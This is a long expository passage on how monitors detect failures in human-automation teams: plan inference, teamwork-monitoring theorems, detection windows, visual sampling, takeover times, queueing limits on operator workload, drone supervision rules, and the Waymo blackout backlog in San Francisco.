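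Even with separate sources, the monitor may not know what the readings should be. A radar track can show that a drone has left the direct route to its customer, but not whether it is lost or avoiding a crane. Wilkins and colleagues found that the same event often threatens some plans and not others, so their software compared incoming reports with the team's plan rather than a fixed list of dangers. *A Focused, Context-Sensitive Approach to Monitoring* proposed a similar remedy for machinery with many sensors. Its method simulates the system to predict what each sensor should currently read, and adjusts the alarm thresholds to match.

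The monitor therefore needs to know the acting agent's plan, but should preferably use different sensors. This is hard to arrange because the agent's software usually bases the plan on data from the agent's own sensors.

### Working out the plan from scraps

When nobody reports the plan, a monitor can try to infer it. Kaminka and colleagues built Overseer, a program that monitored the evacuation team's roughly 100 routine messages and inferred what each agent was doing between them. It used the team's list of possible plans, how long each usually took, and the assumption that agents assigned to a joint task were doing it together.

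Overseer identified the current state correctly 84% of the time on average, ranging from 72% to 97% across runs. A version that tracked each agent separately, ignoring the links between teammates, was correct less than 4% of the time. When the researchers hid a random tenth of the messages from Overseer in three runs, accuracy fell by less than 8% in two and by slightly more than 10% in the third.

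Five people new to the task, working from printed messages with no time limit, averaged no more than 70% even on their best run. One expert, the paper's first author, Kaminka, did better than Overseer on one run and worse on two. He already had experience with those runs, so the comparison understates Overseer's performance.

Overseer's weakness appeared when agents crashed or stopped responding. It predicted messages from patterns in successful runs, and these predictions were much less useful in two runs with more failures. Its most efficient method also could not represent teammates following different joint plans, although separate checks could catch many such cases. Filling gaps in the data by assuming normal teamwork works well for tracking a mission's progress, but is more dangerous when the monitor is meant to detect breakdowns in teamwork.

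### What teammates can prove by watching each other

Kaminka and Tambe formally studied what a monitor could guarantee about detecting team failures if it saw only the members' behavior. They counted a team as failing when its members were carrying out different joint plans.

Their three helicopters had four joint plans. In each plan the attackers either flew or landed, and so did the scout (its low hover in the last plan counts as landing):

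| Joint plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the point | Land | Flies ahead |
| Halt on orders | Land | Lands |
| Join the scout | Fly | Lands |

A monitor that sees a scout flying may not be able to tell whether it is following the route or scouting ahead while the others wait. The monitor has to choose among the explanations that fit, and Kaminka and Tambe proved the consequences of different ways of choosing.

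**A trusting monitor raises no false alarms.** It always picks the explanation in which the team members agree most. If they really do agree, full agreement is one of the explanations that fit what it sees, so the monitor finds no conflict. But it can miss failures. In one case, both attackers failed to notice that they had reached the waiting point and flew on, while the scout noticed and correctly went ahead. An attacker watching the scout saw it flying, as it would if it were still on the route, and concluded that all was well.

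A suspicious monitor picks the explanation of the team's behavior with the most disagreement between members, so it misses no failures. If the members really disagree, the true explanation contains a conflict, and the one the monitor picks contains at least as much disagreement. However, it raises false alarms when a team in full agreement happens to behave ambiguously.

Kaminka and Tambe tested a trusting attacker and a suspicious one on all eight combinations of helicopters noticing or missing the waiting point. The helicopters disagreed in six. The trusting attacker found four of these disagreements and raised no false alarms. The suspicious attacker found all six but also raised false alarms in the two cases where the helicopters agreed.

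No single monitor can be guaranteed both to catch every disagreement over plans and to avoid false alarms if it always makes the same choice from the same explanations and judges them only by how much agreement each contains. The proof uses two agents. Suppose the monitor is carrying out plan 1 and its teammate behaves identically under plans 1 and 2. Whichever plan the teammate is following, the monitor sees the same behavior and has the same explanations to choose from, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong for one of the two plans. This is the case of *d′* = 0, where the evidence does not separate the problem from normal operation at all.

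A monitor can do somewhat better by comparing the trusting explanation with the suspicious one. There is certainly a failure if the trusting explanation contains a conflict, and certainly none if the suspicious explanation contains no conflict. If only the suspicious explanation contains a conflict, the monitor has to ask. This settled four of the eight combinations. In the other four, the attacker would need to send a message.

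**A whole team watching itself can guarantee both** under certain conditions. For every pair of plans, the behavior of at least one member, a "key agent", must look different under the two. The helicopter team meets this condition because no two rows of the table are the same. Every member must also watch the key agents and interpret their behavior trustingly.

The trusting interpretation already rules out false alarms, so the proof only has to show that some team member notices each failure. If two members are following different plans, the key agent for that pair cannot behave in a way that fits both, so at least one of the two will see behavior that does not fit its own plan. When the attackers flew past the waiting point, the scout could detect the failure that the attacker missed, because under the scout's plan the attackers should have landed. The team can detect failures that a lone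 monitor misses because each member knows its own plan for certain, while an observer of that member's behavior may not.

### Whether the conditions hold with people in the team

The guarantee covers only disagreements about the joint plan. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three helicopters keep waiting in agreement, and no member has anything to report. In the early data that Kaminka and Tambe collected from their own software teams, more than 30% of reported failures involved a breakdown between teammates, so the guarantee presumably didn't cover many of the rest. It also doesn't cover the weak battery, because the operator, drone and software can all agree that the drone should leave without enough charge to return.

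Even for disagreements, the proofs assume that each monitor's list of possible plans always includes what the teammate is really doing. A designer can ensure this for a software pilot, which chooses from a written library of plans, but people improvise. In the review of aviation incidents that Neogi and colleagues cite, pilots facing an equipment malfunction often had no defined procedure for it. If a pilot does something sensible that is not on the list, a trusting monitor may find no explanation that fits the shared plan and raise a false alarm, which the theorem was supposed to rule out. It may also match the action to the wrong plan and miss a real disagreement.

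Monitoring also depends on the assumption that behavior reveals the plan. A helicopter that is still in the air when it should have landed is easy to spot. But an operator who is checking drone 12 may look the same as one who has forgotten about it, because both may be sitting still in front of the same screen. A supervisor's work is largely looking and thinking, so the human may be the team member whose plan is hardest to observe.

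The theorem for the whole team also requires a "simple" team, in which all members share every joint plan. Thirty drones on separate deliveries do not obviously form such a team. Kaminka and Tambe extended their results for single monitors to cases where members are supposed to do different things, but left the guarantee for a self-monitoring team to future work.

Team members also rarely switch to a new plan at the same instant. Kaminka and Tambe measured this delay in simulated robot soccer, where a game lasts 6,000 time steps. The defenders in their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 steps to agree on a new plan when they could not communicate and 6.8 when they could. Until the members agree, the team counts as failing by the formal definition, although most of these disagreements resolve on their own. A monitor that reported every disagreement would therefore be of little use to a busy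 operator, even though each report would be correct.

Still, Kaminka and Tambe noticed that human observers usually spotted the helicopters' failures quickly, even without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. One attacker had landed while the other was still flying, which was enough to show that there was a problem. The software pilots had missed it because each was waiting for a message instead of comparing its own behavior with its teammates'.

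Some plans cannot be told apart by watching any team member's behavior. For these, Kaminka and Tambe recommend that designers find the risky points in advance and require a message there. In a drone operation, the operator might have to confirm which drone they are checking before the software lets it leave. This would require one message per departure, far fewer than it would take to track everything the operator does.

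## Can a problem be found early enough to correct it?

Suppose a drone's battery starts to drain too fast in mid-flight. The problem appears in the data immediately, when the drone has six minutes of power left. (The drone figures in this section are invented unless they come from a named source or an accident report.) To save the drone, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the drone then has to fly to a safe landing place. If understanding takes 30 seconds, deciding 20, sending the command 10 and the flight to the landing place 60, these steps take two minutes. That leaves a time window of four minutes in which the operator can notice the problem and still correct it.

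If an operator spots a drone's battery fault after five minutes, when the drone has one minute left and needs two to reach safety, the detection should count as a miss even though it was correct.

A late detection may still have some value, because the operator might be able to land the drone in the nearest field. Better remedies often take longer, so the operator has to detect the problem earlier to use them.

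### Too early or too late

An early check leaves more time to correct a problem, but the facts needed to tell whether there is one may not exist yet. In the earlier example of two charging batteries, the readings are equal ten minutes before departure and 20 percentage points apart at departure, so the gap grows by two points a minute.

Suppose gauge readings vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Five minutes before departure the gap is 10 points, so *d′* is 2, and an operator using a midway threshold again catches 84% of the faulty batteries and holds back 16% of the sound ones. At departure the gap is 20 points and *d′* is 4, so those rates become 98% and 2%.

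If swapping a battery takes five minutes, the earlier check leaves just enough time to do it. The later check is far more accurate, but every drone that fails it will leave five minutes late. Which check is better depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a missed fault or a needless swap.

### How often to check

A fault in flight can begin at any moment, so the operator has to keep coming back to each drone. Suppose the operator checks it every *T* minutes. A problem is detectable for *w* minutes before it does harm, and correcting it takes *r* minutes. A check is in time only if it falls within the first *w* − *r* minutes. If the problem starts at a random moment, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T* minutes, so

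chance of a timely check = (*w* − *r*) / *T*

up to a maximum of 1. When *r* is longer than *w*, the chance is zero.

For the draining battery, *w* is 6 and *r* is 2. The table gives the chance of a timely check, the overall hit rate if the operator recognizes the fault in 84% of timely checks, and the share of one person's time needed to check five drones for 30 seconds each.

| Interval between checks | Timely check | Overall hit rate | Time spent checking |
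|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 minutes | 100% | 84% | 62.5% |

Checking each drone every two minutes would put two checks inside the window. If the errors in the two checks were independent, the operator would catch 97% of the faults. The chance of a false alarm on a drone with no fault would also rise, from 16% with one check to 29% with two. But five drones would then need two and a half minutes of checking every two minutes, which is more than one person can do.

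The formula gives too optimistic a result when correction times vary. Suppose *r* is one minute in half of all cases and three minutes in the other half. The average is still two minutes, but checks every four minutes now come in time for all of the one-minute cases and only three-quarters of the three-minute cases, which is 87.5% of cases overall.

The formula also holds only if problems start at random times, which they may not. In the Arizona crane accident, Amazon's scans were about five hours apart, and the first drone hit the crane about 1 hour 49 minutes after its crew had raised it. If stopping the flights took nine minutes, randomly timed scans at that interval would have had about a one in three chance of preventing the collision. But construction crews tend to start in the morning, so a scan just before they start will miss new cranes more often than a randomly timed scan would.

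### The dials of Senders and the payoffs of Sheridan

This view of checking goes back to research on how people watch instruments. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) describes an observer whose uncertainty about a dial grows after each look, because the pointer moves and the observer forgets the last reading. The observer should look again when the probability that the pointer has left its limits passes a threshold, which depends on how demanding a look is and how serious it would be to miss the problem.

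Their simplest model used a theorem from communications engineering. To reconstruct a signal whose fastest component has a frequency of *W* cycles per second, an observer has to sample it at least 2*W* times per second. Each look takes longer if the observer needs a more precise reading, so the share of time that one dial demands is

2*W* × (*K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*)

where *A* is the typical size of the signal's swings, *E* the error the observer can tolerate, *K* the time needed to take in one bit of information, and *C* a fixed time for moving the eyes and focusing. Adding up these shares gives the load of a whole panel. The last column of the table above is a simpler version of the same sum, looks per minute multiplied by time per look.

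Senders and colleagues acknowledged that most real observers don't need to reconstruct a signal and only want to know whether it has gone outside its limits. An observer with a single dial and no distractions would detect nearly every such event. With several dials, two may need attention at once, and something important may happen on the one that has to wait.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the model. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. They looked more often at dials with faster signals, making 2.44 more looks for each additional signal cycle, not far from the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, including two very slow ones, the increase was only 0.61 looks per cycle. The line fitted to those results implies that people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often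 as the theory required, and at the fastest only half as often.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial test with 86 students and an eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. Their looking patterns closely matched those Senders had found. On average, though, they pressed within half a second of only about half the crossings, and of only 31% on the slowest dial. A viewer who returns to a dial every few seconds will often be looking elsewhere when its pointer crosses, though a slow pointer also makes the exact moment harder to judge. Moving the fast dials from the corners to the middle of the panel raised the overall score only from 48% to 53%.

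The task was much busier than most supervision, with about one crossing per second. The students also used one key for all six dials, so some hits may have been lucky.

Participants were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away, so they were not following a fixed schedule. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* covers both this behavior, called conditional sampling, and the periodic model. An operator who checks a drone again sooner when its reading is doubtful can do better than the periodic formula predicts if the problem develops gradually, but conditional sampling doesn't help with a fault that gives no early sign.

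Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, calculated how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the greatest payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each look. The method estimates, before each look, how much a new reading is likely to improve the decision. A supervisor would therefore check a drone with an hour of spare power less often than one with ten minutes.

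People may not follow such a strategy. When Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were the best choice. A monitor with the same habit would keep returning to drones that could safely wait, leaving less time for the others.

### How long people need to take over

After noticing a problem, a person still has to respond, and most of the evidence on how long that takes comes from automated driving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alarm, or from the critical event if there was no alarm, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

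The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In experiments that compared long and short deadlines, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds more when given the longer deadline. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Takeover times therefore reflect how much time drivers have as well as how fast they can respond.

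Takeover time also depended on what the driver was doing. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This is a reason for caution, because someone facing a rare fault in real work may never have dealt with it before. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with an audible alarm than with a purely visual one.

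A driver who has touched the brake after 2.7 seconds may not yet understand the traffic. Another review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that longer deadlines lead to slower but better takeovers, and that less than 7 seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver. A third review described 10 seconds as adequate. A safety engineer who allowed only for the average time to a first movement would leave out much of the time drivers need to understand the traffic and decide what to do.

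In their 2020 presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the participants knew they were in an experiment. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

A drone operator may need longer than these drivers, who each have only one vehicle to think about and are already in it. The operator has to find the right drone among thirty and work out where it is, what it is doing and what is wrong. But the operator may have only a few simple commands to choose from, and many drone problems develop over minutes.

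### Deciding on less evidence

A monitor who is short of time can decide sooner, but may be wrong more often. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe models in which a person decides once the evidence builds up to a threshold. Time pressure can lower this threshold, so the person decides on less evidence.

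In signal detection theory, moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Deciding before enough evidence has arrived can increase both. Suppose an operator uses the charge left after one flight to tell degraded batteries from sound ones, with a *d′* of 1. With a midway threshold, the operator catches 69% of the degraded batteries and holds back 31% of the sound ones. Averaging the readings from four independent flights doubles *d′* to 2, which improves the rates to 84% and 16%. But waiting for all four readings means flying a possibly degraded battery three more times.

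Time pressure can also narrow people's attention to the most obvious cues, according to Neerincx and colleagues. They report that people under stress consider fewer alternatives and become more committed to their first choice. The stress may begin before the deadline, because people anticipate it. Experts may be less affected, since experience can give them rules of thumb that work well when there is no time for analysis.

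Neerincx and colleagues recommend that teams prepare for emergencies by forecasting problems, rehearsing responses, and planning when a person should step in. In the formula, a good forecast makes *w* longer and a prepared response makes *r* shorter. The recommendations come from a literature review and two expert workshops, not from an experiment that measured how much time they would save. Under the same guidelines, teams would also continuously monitor their own performance, workload and stress, which would itself take time.

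### When the machine acts first

A machine's speed affects whether a person does the work or monitors it. Goodman, Miller and colleagues studied this in *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, using a tablet game where players drew routes to guide spaceships to planets. A new ship appeared every two seconds, and players working alone took an average of 2.6 seconds to deal with each one. A software agent drew a straight route for any ship that had waited two seconds, ignoring obstacles and other ships.

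Goodman and colleagues expected their 36 players to keep drawing most of the routes and leave the agent only those they had no time for. Instead, the players became supervisors who let the agent go first and corrected its mistakes. On average, a player drew the first route for 23 of the 150 ships in each five-minute game, down from 126. Players redrew twice as many routes as before, and the average score rose by 39%.

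In *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, Goodman (2016) then varied the agent's delay in an experiment with 20 people. When the agent acted after 0.1 seconds, players never drew a first route. At 2.6 seconds, the agent still drew 86% of first routes. Players drew slightly more than half at 5.6 seconds and nearly all at 8.6 and 11.6 seconds. Scores fell by about 247 points for each second of delay up to 8.6 seconds, and players rated their workload higher as the delay increased to 5.6 seconds. A few players preferred to work without the agent, but even they scored best with the two shortest delays.

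So the fast agent made people into monitors, and in this game that worked well. Players could redraw a bad route until the ship crashed or arrived, so they still had time to correct the agent after it acted. But a person has to stop an irreversible action, such as dropping a parcel, before it happens, and an agent that acts after a tenth of a second leaves no time to do so. A deliberate delay would give people that time, but Goodman's scores suggest that it may somewhat reduce the team's performance. The scores don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes the players failed to notice.

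### Faults too fast for anyone

Even constant watching cannot help if the correction takes longer than the problem allows. The drone that lost power 4 meters above the ground at Ledbury would have taken about 0.9 seconds to fall, and a fall from 20 meters takes about two seconds. Both are shorter than the average driver's takeover time. A faster pilot could not have prevented the fall either, because the motors had no power.

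Neogi and colleagues give the example of an electric aircraft with eight rotors and a catastrophic fault in the part of its control system that governs them. They say it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do to recover. Even a pilot who understood the fault perfectly might be unable to correct it.

In a functional hazard analysis, engineers list the ways an aircraft's functions can fail and describe how they expect the crew to respond. Neogi and colleagues want them to include the pilot's response time whenever they rely on such a response. An average response time is not enough, because if pilots have only that long to act, a large share of them will act too late.

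Assumptions about how the crew will respond may also be wrong. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE to address human reactions in safety assessments. Specialists can test assumptions about the crew with pilots in a simulator, but according to Neogi and colleagues, the industry has no well-established document on how to validate them.

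If no one could respond to a fault in time, the analysis should not count the crew as protection against it. That protection has to come from something else, such as a backup system, an automatic response or a check before take-off. But engineers can build automatic responses only for faults they have foreseen, and Neogi and colleagues expect aircraft to keep relying on people to handle unforeseen ones.

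Designers can give those people more time by leaving larger margins. In the battery example, two more minutes of reserve power would extend *w* from six minutes to eight. The operator could keep checking every five minutes, and the checks would always come in time instead of 80% of the time.

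## What happens to monitoring when there is too much else to do?

A plan to check each drone every five minutes works only if the operator is free when the checks are due. Operators also reroute drones, answer calls, watch the weather and approve departures. When one of these tasks comes up at the same time as a check, the operator has to postpone one of them, usually the check.

### Why the check waits

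As Neogi and colleagues pointed out, late work has immediate consequences, while a skipped check usually has none. Suppose again that one departure in 60 involves a degraded battery. (These figures, and those in the queueing examples below, are invented.) If an operator skips ten checks, there is an 85% chance that all ten batteries were sound. Each skipped check saves half a minute and does no visible harm, so the operator learns from experience that skipping is safe.

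The benefit of checking batteries is clear only over many checks. If each check takes 30 seconds and catches 84% of degraded batteries, an operator has to spend 36 minutes making about 71 checks to catch one. A company that compared 36 minutes of wages with the price of a drone and any damage from a crash would want the checks done. But an operator with three calls waiting is weighing a 30-second delay now against a fault that probably isn't there.

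### A queue with one server

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly delays grow as an operator gets busier. Its simplest model has a single server, here the operator, who deals with one request at a time in order of arrival. Suppose each vehicle needs attention every 10 minutes on average, for 1.5 minutes on average. Then *n* vehicles keep the operator busy for a share of the time equal to

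*ρ* = 1.5*n* / 10

and the mean wait before the operator gets to a request is

*W* = 1.5*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) minutes.

The chance that a request waits longer than *t* minutes is *ρ* × e^(−(1 − *ρ*)*t*/1.5).

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 minutes | 3% |
| 4 | 60% | 2.3 minutes | 16% |
| 6 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 65% |

Going from two vehicles to six triples the work but makes the mean wait 21 times as long. An operator who is busy 90% of the time has only 10% left to clear a backlog, so one long task or a few requests close together can cause long delays for the requests that follow. Seven vehicles would need 105% of the operator's time, so the queue would grow throughout the shift.

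The draining battery in the earlier example left the operator four minutes to notice the fault. With six vehicles, more than 65% of requests would wait longer than that.

The model also understates how long checks wait, because it assumes the operator handles them in turn, whereas a busy person puts them off. Suppose half of the requests are checks and half are ordinary work, and the operator always chooses ordinary work first. With two vehicles this makes little difference, since ordinary work waits 0.5 minutes on average and checks wait 0.8. With six vehicles, ordinary work waits about 2.5 minutes and checks about 24.5. Deliveries would run almost normally while nearly all the useful monitoring stopped, and a manager who looked only at late deliveries would think the operator was coping.

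### Where the model goes wrong

The table assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that the time they take varies widely, with many short tasks and a few long ones. If every task took exactly 1.5 minutes, the mean waits would be half as long. The figures are also long-run averages. With six vehicles, a queue that starts empty would take hours to reach its average length, so a short busy spell causes shorter waits than the table suggests.

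A more serious problem is that a vehicle in the model can make new requests while it is still waiting for an answer to the last one. This is realistic for scheduled checks, which keep falling due, and for drones that fly on and run into further trouble, but not for a car that stops and waits for help. If a waiting vehicle makes no more requests, and the 10 minutes start only when the operator has finished with it, the mean wait with six vehicles drops from 13.5 minutes to about 1.5, and the chance of waiting more than five minutes drops from 65% to 8%. Anyone using a queueing model to set staffing levels therefore has to know what the vehicles do while they wait.

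Some evidence supports the assumption that people handle one problem at a time. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances in an automated system. The students were slow to solve the problems, partly because they worked through them one after another.

But people are slower than the model's server at moving from one job to the next, because they have to work out which vehicle needs them and what it is doing. If this adds half a minute to each request, the mean wait with four vehicles rises from 2.3 to 8 minutes. People may also hurry when they see a queue forming, which shortens the waits, but an operator who glances at each battery for five seconds will miss faults that a proper check would have found.

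### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can handle. They estimate it from the neglect time (*NT*), which is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (*IT*), which is how long the operator needs to get it ready for another such spell. While one vehicle runs on its own, the operator has time to deal with *NT*/*IT* others, so

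fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

In the queueing example, each 10-minute cycle consists of 1.5 minutes of interaction and 8.5 of neglect. The fan-out is 8.5/1.5 + 1, or about 6.7, so in practice one operator can handle six vehicles.

Six vehicles also produced a mean wait of 13.5 minutes. The formula gives such a high number because it assumes that each vehicle needs attention just as the operator finishes with another. When requests arrive at random, the number of vehicles a person can handle depends on how long a vehicle can safely wait. If a company allows no more than 5% of requests to wait over five minutes, the limit under the queueing model is two vehicles, since with three the share is 7%. It is safer to treat fan-out as an upper limit on vehicles per operator than as a staffing level.

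People may also fail to notice that they have passed the ceiling. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 16 people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch 22 objects from a building with an unknown layout. An operator scored one point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end.

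Operators collected the most objects with about six robots, but they lost steadily more robots as team size grew. Scores were highest with four to six robots. An operator with eight could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two outside, but only three people used fewer robots than they had. Most sent too many in and spent the last minute ordering them out, often empty-handed and sometimes too late. The display didn't warn operators about robots at risk of being left behind until that last minute.

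People often schedule badly under time pressure, so Crandall and colleagues built a model that calculated which robot the operator should attend to next. A second experiment led them to conclude that software should suggest these choices rather than dictate them. Small changes in the operator or the surroundings could make the model's predictions wrong, and operators needed room to use their own judgment.

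### Four drones, ten drones, a hundred drones

NASA's Langley Research Center has studied the same question for drones and air taxis in a project called MPATH. Its early tests had one operator per aircraft. Even so, *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, lists among participants' comments a lost control link that went unnoticed until after the flight. In 2022 the researchers tried controlling two drones at once, one real and one simulated. They found that they needed more information about whichever drone was not in focus on the display, and that the software should make operators confirm which drone they had selected before sending it a command.

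For a later paper, the researchers simulated supervising several aircraft and showed operators static mock-ups of a ten-aircraft display. According to Aerospace America, the operators worried about the amount of information and expected their attention to suffer. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, took this as the first practical indication of how many aircraft one person can supervise.

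The operators were responding to a static picture, in which nothing goes wrong, so they were only predicting how they would cope with ten vehicles. Nobody measured whether they were right. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation, because the number of vehicles an operator can handle depends on what the operator has to do.

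*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a simulation at another NASA center, Ames, in which ten certified drone pilots each managed four drones mapping a wildfire. In the simpler trials, one drone's battery drained too fast. In the harder ones, worsening visibility affected all four drones. The pilots rated their workload as low in both, with no significant difference between them. An automated assistant that reported risks and recommended responses did not significantly change the ratings either.

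Bad weather affecting four drones may have been no harder to handle than one bad battery because the software let a pilot send a command, such as an order to land, to all four at once. The pilot then had one decision to make instead of four. But the trials lasted only about 15 minutes, and ten pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The FAA sponsored a much larger project, A26, by the university research alliance ASSURE. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising groups of two to twenty vehicles. None of the studies flew real vehicles on missions like those that companies plan. Most relied heavily on participants' own ratings of their workload, trust or awareness, and few measured safety outcomes such as collisions and lost aircraft.

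The A26 team then built computer models of two jobs. In one, a single supervisor watched up to 100 delivery drones, each on its own delivery. In the other, the supervisor had up to 11 drones that worked together to light controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery job, the team listed 38 unexpected events and 10 distractions that a supervisor might face. It had also planned an experiment with human operators but dropped it in 2021 when it expanded the modeling. The team concluded that many questions remained before the FAA could write substantial rules. Its models can help decide what to test on people, but they are weak grounds for approving a particular number of drones.

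Two members of the team, Julie Adams and Christopher Sanchez, later ran the study in which Wing's pilots supervised an average of 76 drones with generally normal workload. This seems to conflict with the NASA operators' worries about supervising ten. Much of the difference may come from how often each vehicle needs attention, since a Wing delivery normally needs none. In the queueing model, 76 drones would keep an operator as busy as the four vehicles in the table if each drone needed 1.5 minutes of attention every 190 minutes.

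### What US rules allow

The basic US rule for small drones, section 107.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), bars a person from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. Companies need the FAA's permission to exceed that. Wing's 2025 waiver, for example, set the limit at 50 drones per pilot.

Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case rather than set a single higher number, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. AIN's *Drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026) reported that an operation flying a handful of drones at once under a waiver could grow to 100 or 200 aircraft under the proposal. These figures describe the size of the whole operation, not the number of aircraft each person would handle. The FAA has a legal deadline of December 7, 2026, to issue the final rule,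 according to Ryan.

Judging each case separately makes sense if the workable ratio depends on how often the drones need help. The FAA will then have to ask companies for that rate and how it changes on a bad day. If a storm made 50 drones each need 1.5 minutes of individual attention at once, the last one would wait more than 73 minutes.

### When hundreds of cars needed help at once

Robotaxi supervisors in San Francisco faced a surge of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The worker then acts as a monitor, checking the car's decision on request, and the car stays where it is until the worker answers.

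Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion in some places.

Waymo (2026) reported the timing in a filing to California's utilities commission. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and response times lengthened. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' behavior caused some of these stops, so the figure overstates the effect of slow responses. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

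A surge doesn't have to be enormous to produce long delays. Suppose a team of remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five cars a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting, with a 15-minute wait for the next one to ask. (These numbers are invented. San Francisco has no access to data on how long the real stops lasted, because Waymo treats them as confidential.)

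The simple queueing model would not have predicted the surge because it assumes that each vehicle's requests are independent of the others', but a single power cut prompted requests from many cars at once. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the remote workers might have had to free certain cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

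City staff could see which cars were stuck but had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo to report them. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counted 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to the company's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One caller spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a later city hearing summarized by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologized and said that the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and its answers to the cars.

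The same pressure weakened the city's own monitoring. Employees put running the service ahead of writing reports, so the records show fewer blocked buses and trains than transit controllers described. The missing reports harmed nobody that evening, but without them the city could not later measure how much disruption the cars had caused.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo's remedies fit that view. Its filing describes a new internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a district resembles the group command in the wildfire simulation, because one human decision replaces many. However, cars in a marked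 district will cross more dark signals without a person confirming that it is safe.

### Workload and missed failures

When tasks queue up, a busy operator reaches a problem late. Workload may also make people less likely to deal with a problem on the screen in front of them. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students doing simulated air traffic control.

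For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the student decided what to do. In both groups it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves. Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload from 1 to 10.

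For each point that a student's reported workload rose above their own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation then missed. This figure comes from a logistic model, where such ratios normally apply to odds. If this one does, a student who usually resolved 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% after a one-point rise and 57% after a two-point rise. The effect was stronger with the highlighting automation, which left students more to do. Students who reported higher workloads than their peers did not perform significantly worse overall, so a change from a monitor's own normal workload may be more informative than a fixed limit for everyone.

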